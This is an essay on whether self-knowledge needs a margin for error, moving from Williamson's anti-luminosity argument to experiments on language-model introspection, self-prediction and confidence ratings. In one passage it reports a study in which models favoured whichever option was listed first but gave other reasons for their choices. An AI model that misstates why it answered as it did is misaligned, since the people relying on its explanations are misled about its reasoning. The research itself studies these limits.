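Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, finds this result hard to accept. In Williamson's example, Mr Magoo judges a tree's height by eye and may be wrong by up to an inch in either direction. Williamson's principle limits how many levels of knowledge Magoo can have (knowing, knowing that he knows, and so on), even about the fact that the tree is not a thousandth of an inch tall. Dutant proposes that the margin should surround Magoo's estimate instead of the tree's true height. If Magoo estimates 99 inches, the tree must be between 98 and 100 inches tall, so he can know that it is not 101.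 Under Williamson's principle, he could not know this if the tree were really 100 inches tall, because 101 is within an inch of that height.

In Dutant's version, whether Magoo knows that he knows depends on how accurately he can tell what his own estimate is. He needs a further margin for error if he can mistake an estimate of 100 for an estimate of 99, but not if he is always right about what his estimate is. Dutant remarks in passing that Magoo's estimate of his own estimate could be one system's information about the state of another, in a brain or in an artificial system.

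The number of levels a person has may also matter little. Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that someone can go from one level to arbitrarily many without her knowledge improving in any way. If so, the woman at 57 has no reason to trust her knowledge less than the woman at 62 does.

### True but unknown

Signal detection theory also implies a limit near the boundary. Suppose each feeling produces an internal response that varies randomly around the feeling's true strength with a standard deviation of 2, and the woman reports feeling cold whenever the response is 50 or more.

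| True strength | Distance from the boundary | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 52 | 2 | 84% |
| 54 | 4 | 98% |
| 54.7 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 55 | 5 | 99.4% |

On the standard bell curve, 99% of values lie above −2.33, so to be right 99% of the time she needs a distance of 2.33 × 2, or about 4.7 units. A margin of 5 is like a demand for slightly more than 99% reliability. The comparison also suggests that less noise would narrow the margin. If the noise were half as large, she would need a distance of only about 2.3.

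But when the noise follows a bell curve, an error is possible at any distance, so a margin of this kind depends on the chosen standard of reliability. Williamson does not define knowledge by a percentage. As Srinivasan explains, Williamson thinks we cannot judge which cases are similar enough to matter without also judging what counts as knowledge.

The theories also differ about feelings between 50 and 55. Signal detection theory predicts some false reports. At a strength of 52, for example, the woman will deny feeling cold 16% of the time. Williamson's argument concludes that the other 84% of her reports, though true, do not express knowledge. It does not predict any false reports, so an experiment in which nobody made a mistake would not refute it. Merlo uses this point to defend self-knowledge in *Privileged access without luminosity*. One can accept Williamson's conclusion and still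 hold that people's beliefs about their own mental states are mostly or even always right.

In this respect, Williamson's conclusion is weaker than Morales's theory, which predicts mistaken judgements about faint experiences. But Williamson's conclusion also applies to states that are not faint, such as a vivid colour experience close to the border between red and orange.

A person near the boundary might also be justified in believing that she feels cold even if she doesn't know that she does. Berker calls a condition lustrous if, whenever it holds, a person can justifiably believe that it holds. He points out that justified beliefs can be false, so justification does not require safety. A man can be justified in believing that a book is on his desk at home even though a burglar has just taken it.

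Smithies shows in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* that this retreat is less secure than it looks. Suppose the woman can always justifiably believe that she feels cold when she does, and that she doesn't when she doesn't. If she could also be justified in falsely believing that she feels cold, she would have justification for two contradictory beliefs at once. So her justified beliefs about feeling cold could never be false. That would remove the reason for exempting them from a margin for error, although Smithies thinks that showing they need one takes further argument.

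### Feelings that depend on beliefs about them

Berker mainly objects that Williamson treats a feeling too much like the temperature outside. If a woman is judging whether the air is below a certain temperature, it would be a fluke if she stopped believing so at exactly the moment the air reached that temperature. Most defenders of luminosity think feelings are different, because a feeling and a careful person's belief about it are not fully separate. Brian Weatherson, for example, has suggested that a single brain state could be both. If a person who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold never believes it falsely, there can be no close case in which she still believes it after she has stopped feeling cold.

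Berker objects that Williamson's argument assumes no such connection exists, the very claim that defenders of luminosity deny. He does not claim to have proved that the connection exists, but he does think that feelings and beliefs must be connected somehow. He cannot make sense of a being who believes that he has a splitting headache and that there is a lump of coal in front of him, while he has no headache and his visual experience is of a snowball.

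A second version of Williamson's argument allows for such a connection by replacing belief with degrees of confidence. The woman's confidence that she feels cold falls gradually during the morning. At the last moment she feels cold, she is just confident enough to count as believing it. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, although she no longer feels cold. On this version, a person does not know something if there is a close case in which she is almost as confident of it but it is false. The woman's last true belief is therefore not knowledge, even if her belief and her feeling end together.

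Berker considers the test too strict. He measures the feeling of cold in imaginary units called freezons, which fall from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon, and supposes that the woman's confidence that she feels cold falls in step with them, from 100% to zero. If belief requires confidence above 80%, and feeling cold requires more than 30 freezons, the belief and the feeling end together. She is never wrong about whether she feels cold, yet she would still count as unreliable at the boundary under the test. Berker compares her to a light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly at the exact temperature, but people are right to rely on one that works well.

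Srinivasan answers with examples of two people who watch glasses of water. One of them, Henry, has a level of confidence that a glass is at least half full that always equals the fraction of the glass that is full. He believes it is at least half full only when it is, just as the woman in Berker's example believes she feels cold only when she does. But when the glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, so his confidence is far from perfectly reliable.

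Henrietta is a better judge. Her confidence that a draining glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. An instant earlier, she is 79% confident of the same claim, which is still false. If she had to make several decisions at that instant, she would probably act on the false claim in some of them. Srinivasan takes this as a reason to deny that she knows the claim an instant later, when it is true. Henrietta could know it as soon as it became true only if her confidence jumped from low to high exactly at the halfway point, and physical systems rarely change that abruptly.

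This reply still compares feelings to things a person observes. Srinivasan grants that someone can reject the comparison by holding that feeling cold simply is believing, after reflection, that one feels cold. On that view, the belief has no separate feeling to track. Srinivasan thinks this defence has a drawback, because self-knowledge would no longer be an achievement in the way other knowledge is.

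Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, tries to defend luminosity without rejecting the test based on confidence. He suggests that a belief can contain the feeling it is about, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. Suppose a man thinks "I currently feel this", where "this" includes the feeling itself. When the feeling changes, the belief changes with it, so he cannot be wrong. The belief he had a moment ago also remains true, because it was about that moment. Such beliefs do seem safe, but "I currently feel this" is true whatever the man feels, so he cannot learn from it whether his feeling counts as cold, which was the original question.

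### An argument from confidence alone

In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman (2020) reach Williamson's conclusion without assuming that knowledge requires safety. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that she relies on it in nearby situations, which differs from how probable she thinks it is. Suppose Billy knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black ball, and he pays $1 for a ticket that wins $1,000 if the next ball is black. He thinks the ball is 99% likely to be red, but he does not act as though it will be, so his confidence that it will be red is zero in their sense.

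Goldstein and Waxman then imagine an ideally reliable person, who relies on the claim that she feels cold in exactly those situations where it is true. Her confidence equals the share of nearby situations in which she feels cold. If nearby situations are all equally likely, and her feeling is within the distance d of the boundary, that share is

(s + d − b) / 2d

where s is the strength of the feeling and b is the boundary. With the boundary at 50 and d equal to 5, her confidence is 50% at a strength of 50, 70% at 52 and 100% at 55. If knowledge requires confidence above 80%, she cannot know that she feels cold until the strength passes 53. The argument works for any threshold above 50%.

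Goldstein and Waxman also reject the test that Srinivasan defends, because in their model it holds only if several quantities happen to have the right values. They therefore disagree in part with both sides of the earlier dispute.

Surprisingly, the ideal person in Goldstein and Waxman's own argument never relies on anything false. Someone who sides with Berker could ask why a person who relies on a claim exactly when it is true should fail to know it. Goldstein and Waxman answer that knowledge requires confidence, in their special sense of the word, and that the ideal person's confidence is too low near the boundary. But it is low only because of what is true in other situations, and a defender of luminosity may deny that knowledge requires this kind of confidence.

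### Whether a language model meets the premises

Philosophers do not appear to have applied Williamson's argument to language models. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that these models may be capable of genuine introspection and may even be better at it than people. If so, it matters whether their self-knowledge also requires a margin for error. The analysis below is a first attempt to answer this question and assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model's reports can express knowledge.

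The argument requires a state that can change by small steps, and language models have such states. With concept injection, a researcher could recreate the slow morning by injecting a strong pattern for "sea" and gradually weakening it. The probability that a model assigns to a sentence can also change by small steps. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used such probabilities to measure what 21 open models know about language, including grammar. The condition of assigning one sentence a higher probability than another has an exact boundary, where the two probabilities are equal.

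In ordinary use, a model's input changes by whole words, and adding a single "not" may change its activations a great deal. Models may therefore be near the boundary between two states less often than a person who slowly goes from feeling cold to feeling warm. This does not undermine the argument against luminosity, which only requires that a series of close cases be possible.

### How finely a model's reports discriminate

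Srinivasan's premise is that similar situations give people similar dispositions to believe. Something similar holds for a language model's answers, because the probabilities it computes for each next word normally change smoothly with its activations. Suppose someone asks whether an injected pattern has a strength of at least 50, and the probability of "yes" is 45% at a strength of 49 and 55% at 51. If the software picks words at random according to these probabilities, the model will often answer wrongly at both strengths.

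If saying "yes" counts as relying on the claim, then under Goldstein and Waxman's definition the model's confidence is the share of nearby runs in which it says "yes". At the boundary that share is about half, which is too low for knowledge.

The software may instead always pick the most probable word. The answer then switches from "no" to "yes" at one exact strength, though the probability behind it still rises smoothly. This switch resembles the jump that would make Henrietta's knowledge complete, but it must also happen in the right place. If training has put it at 47, the model will wrongly say "yes" at strengths from 47 to just below 50. Even if the switch is at exactly 50 for one wording of the question, a slightly different wording could move it. The model would then be wrong in a close case, so its right answer to the original question would be unsafe.

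A model's reports may also be much coarser than its states. Smithies gives the example of a person who can distinguish two shades of red side by side but not one after the other. Her experience may represent the exact shade, even though she is no better than chance at judging which shade she is experiencing. A single layer of a language model can contain thousands of numbers, while a confidence rating may have only five possible values.

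Evidence on how well models know their own states is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested whether a model's answers to questions about sentences predicted its own probabilities better than the answers of another model with nearly identical knowledge did, and found that they did not. *Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts about them. Both studies tested whether a model has special access to itself, not how small a difference in its states it can report, so they do not show how wide its margin for error would be.

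### Whether exact computation removes the margin

Given the same input and settings, a model computes the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences. This removes one source of human error, the neural noise that makes the same feeling produce different responses on different occasions. A margin is still needed, because safety depends on what happens in similar cases and not only in repetitions of the same case. For example, someone who looks at a clock stopped at three o'clock when it happens to be three doesn't learn the time from it, because the clock would have shown three at any other time too.

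The small gaps between the numbers a computer can store do not exempt a model from the argument either. In one format common in language models, the values next to 50 are 49.75 and 50.25, so the strength of a state cannot change by less than a quarter of a unit there. Williamson's morning is also a series of separate moments, and Berker notes that the feeling could change in small steps without affecting the argument. Close cases need not lie on a continuous scale. Egré (2006), *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of a person who believes that 5 is prime but not that 7 is. Most people would deny that this person knows that 5 is prime.

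A simple program can test exactly whether a stored number is at least 50, always answering "yes" at 50 and "no" at 49.75. Because its answer changes exactly at the threshold, this condition would be luminous for the program if it counted as knowing anything. A language model's answers about itself normally come from connections it learned in training, which may only approximate such a test. A developer could add a tool that reads an activation and inserts the result into the model's text, but the model would then be reading a measurement instead of introspecting.

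Some facts about a model may need no margin for another reason. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin principles fail when the relevant quantity is the same in all close cases. A model's number of layers, for instance, does not vary from one conversation to the next, so for a model with 80 layers there is no close case in which it has 79. A model that reports this number may have read it in a document, in which case the report involves no introspection. Activations vary with every input, so this exception does not cover them.

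Two other proposals are relevant to how wide a model's margin would be. Egré argues that knowledge is modular, so the margin that limits perception need not limit a person's knowledge of what she knows. Similarly, a separate process in a model might report a state more or less accurately than the state represents the world. Baltag and van Benthem consider the standard margin principle defective and show how combining imprecise observations can give more precise knowledge. For example, if two measurements of a tree, each accurate to within an inch, give 100 and 102 inches, the tree must be exactly 101 inches tall.

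Researchers can average out errors more easily with a model than with a person, because they can restore the model to the same state and ask about it many times in different words. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 answers would reduce a standard deviation of 2 to 0.2, and the distance needed for 99% accuracy from 4.7 to about 0.5. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the wordings shared. It would also make only the researchers' estimate more precise, since the model would be no better informed when it gave any single answer.

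### Reports that make themselves true

An objection like Berker's applies to the confidence a model states. If a model writes "my rating is 80%", its rating is 80%, because writing this is how it gives the rating. It could not easily have written the same words and given a different rating, so the report is safe without a margin for error.

*Luminosity in the stream of consciousness* (Jenkins, 2018) suggests that mental acts may be luminous even if states such as feeling cold are not, since a person who is making a judgement plausibly must know that she is. The safety of a model's report does not show whether the model has any comparable awareness of giving a rating.

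The rating itself, the one part of a chatbot's report that cannot be wrong, is the least useful part to users. They usually want to know how likely the answer is to be right, or how strongly the model's computations favoured it. Writing "80%" does not make either of these 80%. If the model assigned its answer a probability of 62%, the rating misdescribes that probability, just as a person can misdescribe a feeling.

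A report can also change the state it describes. Once a model has written "I am not sure", it processes those words as it continues, and they may make the rest of its answer more hesitant. Because this hesitancy comes after the report, it does not show that the model was in an uncertain state when it began to write.

A developer could tie a model's rating more closely to its behaviour by using one internal number both to set the rating and to decide whether the model acts on its answer. The rating would then closely match the model's confidence in Goldstein and Waxman's sense, which is the chance that it relies on the answer in nearby situations. Such a model would come closer to Berker's picture of a state tied to reports about it. It could still be badly calibrated, because neither the rating nor the behaviour would have to match how often its answers are right.

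## The view that AI self-reports may not read internal states at all

Signal detection theory and Williamson's argument both assume that a self-report depends on the state it describes, so a state far from a boundary is easier to report than one near it. A language model's report may not depend on the model's state at all. The model could instead use the wording of the prompt to choose a fitting description from what people have written about their minds.

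A self-report that does not read an internal state would have a different pattern of errors from one that reads it imprecisely. In an invented example, a state has a strength from 0 to 100 and counts as present from 50 upwards. One model reads the state with noise of standard deviation 10. Another model's answers come from the wording of the prompt and are "present" 70% of the time, whatever the state.

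| True strength | Right answer | Model that reads its state is right | Model that answers from the prompt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Absent | Over 99.9% | 30% |
| 40 | Absent | 84% | 30% |
| 60 | Present | 84% | 70% |
| 90 | Present | Over 99.9% | 70% |

The second model is wrong about the strongest states as often as about barely present ones. Its reports would be more accurate if the prompts that suggest a state also tended to produce it, but it still wouldn't be reading its internal states.

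### People explaining their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain their behaviour in this way. In one experiment, 81 male students memorised word pairs and then did a word association task. One pair was "ocean-moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs they tested had an effect, and on average the share of students giving the intended answer doubled from 10% to 20%.

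Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

About half of the students who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, so any single denial might have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson therefore asked students directly about the word pairs and divided the number who reported an influence by an estimate of the number actually influenced. Across the eight answers, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, about 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

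Other people read a description of the experiment and judged how likely each pair was to have an effect. Their judgements tended to agree with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. The students were no better at reporting strong influences than weak ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour judge which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would.

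In their other studies, people missed a real influence on their judgement or reported one that could not be detected. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet virtually all of them denied that position had mattered. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

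Reports based on plausibility will sometimes be right. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers' reports of how these details had affected their ratings of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. But people who had never seen the file predicted those effects about as well (0.98). For the other three ratings, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction.

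This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have disputed the statistics in the Nisbett and Bellows study and found signs of self-knowledge in the same data. The research concerns the causes of judgements, so it doesn't show that people are equally mistaken about whether they are in pain.

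Language models make similar mistakes about what caused their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Turpin and colleagues in which the prompt contained sample multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always listed first. The models started to favour the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

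Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not provide. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation about the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". A model uses its internal states for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that judgement introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses values in memory, and one that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

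They applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had models read short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An's team calculated a score for each statement from a model's activations and used the scores to sort the statements into two groups. They then gave the model examples labelled by group and asked it to sort new statements. Its success seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

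Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the model has processed the sentence. It sorted the statements at least as well as the model did, so the task did not require access to anything deeper. They also made a version in which the score had no connection with the statements' meaning. The score still came from the activations, so a model that could read them might have succeeded, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. They got the same result from another model that could take in enough examples to learn an arbitrary score, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain the drop.

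Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can tell how strongly they hold competing beliefs, and a similar classifier did well on this test. A prompt might contradict what the model has learned, for example by stating that Rome is the capital of France. The classifier received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted the strength of the false belief in Llama 3 70B with 55% accuracy, compared with 54% for the model itself. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 50% and 42%.

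Lindsey's concept injection experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design, because the researcher changes the model's activations but not the text. Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt instead pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by a word. Gemma reported an injected thought on 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of trials with only a strange prompt, and none of the trials with neither.

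Those models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", and "injected" might be the more reasonable choice for a model whose prompt says it is obsessed with apples. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. None of the models reliably distinguished injections from prompt manipulations. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40% of the real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulations.

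This shows that success in the original task is not enough to establish self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that self-monitoring is absent. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its own states accurately without knowing where they came from. They also tested only models with publicly available weights, because they had no access to the internals of Lindsey's Claude models.

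### What an outsider could find out

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test for AI than Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. It defines introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that takes no more computation. Song, Lederman and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. Her fever causes her to report correctly that she has one, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

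Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's words. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The sentence had to be factual, "crazy" or neither, and its subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, even though the researchers varied the real temperature from 0 to 2.

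Song and colleagues compared these reports with judgements by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' judgements, and neither were better than guessing. The comparison included only temperatures of 0.5 or less and 1.5 or more, so the errors were not limited to borderline cases.

Temperature, however, is unusually hard for a model to introspect on. The software applies it after the network has calculated its scores for the next word, so the setting leaves traces only in the words chosen. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* avoided this problem by asking about probabilities that come from the network itself, and it also found no sign of privileged access.

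### Models that predict their own behaviour

The main earlier evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, which trained models to answer questions about what they would do. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its response if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model could not write out its response or any reasoning first.

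After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour on new tasks with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. Even with more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%).

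The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

*Looking Inward* suggests that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then extracting the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access but say it would not be second-order computation, because the model need not represent anything about its own processing. Song and colleagues also cite the result as evidence of privileged access, but their definition arguably excludes it, since an outsider with access to the model could give it the original prompt and read off the second letter with about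 the same amount of computation.

Self-simulation would again produce errors near a boundary. If a model is almost equally likely to write "Fuji" and "Kilimanjaro", a small disturbance could make it simulate one and write the other, but its prediction should be reliable if it nearly always writes "Fuji". The models had some information about how close the probabilities of competing answers were. Although Llama had trained only on its most likely answers, training reduced the average difference between the probabilities it gave to different letters and its real behaviour from 23.0 points to 8.7. When GPT-4o trained on the same Llama behaviour, the average difference was 21.3 points.

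Other failures were not caused by close contests between possible answers. The models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, probably because they could not simulate a long text before answering. They also had no special insight into whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

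Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Model size may partly explain the difference, since the advantage in *Looking Inward* was less than one percentage point for the weakest model, GPT-3.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

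### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Predicting an output is less useful than explaining what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different considerations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as choosing between flats for Macbeth. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for features such as floor area and ceiling height. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

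The researchers inferred each model's weights from its later choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, because the weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. Without the training, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01).

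Practice at reporting some characters' weights raised the correlations for the remaining characters to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80, which suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism does not apply to every kind of decision.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. A model that learned to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have learned to say that Macbeth prefers them, so it could recall this description without examining how it chooses. Singh and colleagues note that the models have privileged access only compared with an observer who cannot watch them choose. Anyone who collects enough of their choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did.

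A report can be accurate without being based on the internal state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state how active one of their own artificial neurons was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another number, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to use other signals that normally vary with the neuron. If those signals stay the same, even a very large change in the neuron can leave the report unchanged.

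Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a common cause of choices and reports. They repeated the training on characters' choices with the open model Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights.

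Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions were more similar in the accurate reporters (0.34, where 1 means identical) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). In the accurate reporters, components in the 38th layer mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, the components that mattered most for choosing were in the 49th layer, which may be too late for the mechanisms that produce reports to use their output.

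This is the best evidence here that a model's report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. It also suggests that where a model stores a preference matters as well as how strongly it learns it, because the models that reported poorly had learned their preferences well but stored them in the wrong place.

### Detecting anything unusual

Even if a model detects only that something is unusual, its reports may show a threshold. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a set level. The rule involves no introspection in their sense, but it would detect only strong injections.

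Suppose each trial gets a score for how unusual the model's activations are. On ordinary trials, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports an injection whenever the score exceeds 2.

| What happens | Average of the measure | Reports of an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2% |
| Weak injection | 1 | 16% |
| Medium injection | 2 | 50% |
| Strong injection | 4 | 98% |
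| Strange prompt, no injection | 3 | 84% |

The rows for injections resemble results from a perception experiment, and d' and the criterion describe them correctly. But the boundary is between usual and unusual activity, rather than between having a particular thought and not having it. A strong injection of "sea" during a conversation about sailing might go unreported because it changes little.

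Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show how little a model may need to correctly report an alteration to its activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one. With a strong alteration at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple classifier reading the activations reached 99.1%. The classifier located alterations better than chance even in untrained networks with random weights, so the alteration leaves an obvious trace for a model to use. With an alteration of the same relative strength at the seventh layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, so a threshold measured at one layer may not apply at another.

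Some models do not seem to use such a trace. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models and found that none could report better than chance whether anything had changed. Yet simple classifiers detected the alterations from the activations with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. The weak-evidence view cannot explain this failure, because the evidence was in the network but did not reach the answer. Some of it did reach one model's confidence ratings, which were lower after an alteration even though its yes-or-no answer was always the same.

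### Where the errors should fall

The competing explanations predict different errors, and a researcher can test them by varying the strength of a state separately from the text.

| What the report draws on | Where errors should be most common | Effect of making the state stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and human descriptions of minds | Where the text is a poor guide to the state | None, if the text stays the same |
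| A detector of anything unusual | On strange prompts, and on states that barely disturb normal activity | Fewer misses, if the activity also becomes more unusual |
| The state itself | Near the boundary | Fewer errors |

An outside model that sees the same text should make much the same errors as a model that bases its self-reports on that text. If the model instead reads its own state, the two should share errors only where the text happens to mislead both.

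A model could also base its report on both the text and a reading of its internal state. Suppose a prompt implies that a state is four times as likely to be present as absent. If the model's internal evidence favours "absent" by two to one, the combined odds still favour "present" by two to one, so it should answer "present". If that evidence favours "absent" by twenty to one, it should answer "absent". Text should therefore influence reports most where the internal evidence is weak, such as near the boundary between "present" and "absent". If a prompt sways reports there, that doesn't show that the model has no access to its state.

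Cases in which a strong internal state conflicts with the text are more revealing. For example, a researcher might inject a strong pattern for "sea" into a model while prompting it to think about deserts. If the model answered "sea", the researcher would still need to check whether it was reporting its internal state, because the injection makes that word more likely in answer to any question.

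## Whether AI confidence in answers follows the human patterns

Confidence in an answer is the easiest AI self-report to check, because researchers can compare it with an answer key. A model can give useful confidence ratings without reading its internal states, but researchers can still use them to test whether it makes the same errors as people. As a task gets harder, people's confidence separates right from wrong answers less well, while their metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for task performance, stays about the same. People are also more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and low scorers overestimate themselves the most.

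### Efficiency in two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean provide the best test of efficiency, because each of their tasks has two possible answers, as meta-d' requires. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were missing a "the", whether they were positive or negative, and whether they came from speech or writing. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 in each of the other tasks. The fourth column of the table gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, and a value of 0.50 means that confidence does not help distinguish the two.

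| Model | Task | d' | Correct answer rated higher | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
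| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1 by more than sampling error can explain. Every model therefore lost some of its evidence when rating its confidence, unless that evidence doesn't follow a bell curve, which can also lower the ratio.

DeepSeek's results look the most like the human ones. Its d' fell from 3.24 in the sentiment task to 1.26 in the missing-word task, and its confidence went from fairly informative (0.80) to nearly useless (0.57), but its M-ratio stayed close to 0.7. The weak-evidence view predicts this pattern, since the model had less evidence but used about the same share of it. GPT-5's M-ratio was also stable. Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69, which suggests that its self-monitoring was worse on the harder tasks. However, the tasks differ in kind as well as in difficulty, so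 they don't isolate the effect of difficulty as well as dimming an image does.

DeepSeek on the sentiment task scores higher than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task by the unadjusted measure (0.80 against 0.67), but lower by the M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

An unbiased observer with a d' of 1.24 is right 73% of the time, close to the 75% that often defines a threshold in two-choice experiments. The results therefore extend down to near-threshold performance, where people are said to judge themselves badly, but not to performance just above chance. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

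DeepSeek and Mistral occasionally gave their lowest confidence rating to sentiment answers that were wrong more often than right. An observer with an unbiased criterion would have chosen the other answer in these cases. Servajean and Servajean attribute the pattern to where the models placed their criteria. A model that requires extra evidence before it answers "positive" will sometimes answer "negative" when the evidence slightly favours "positive", and a low rating is then appropriate.

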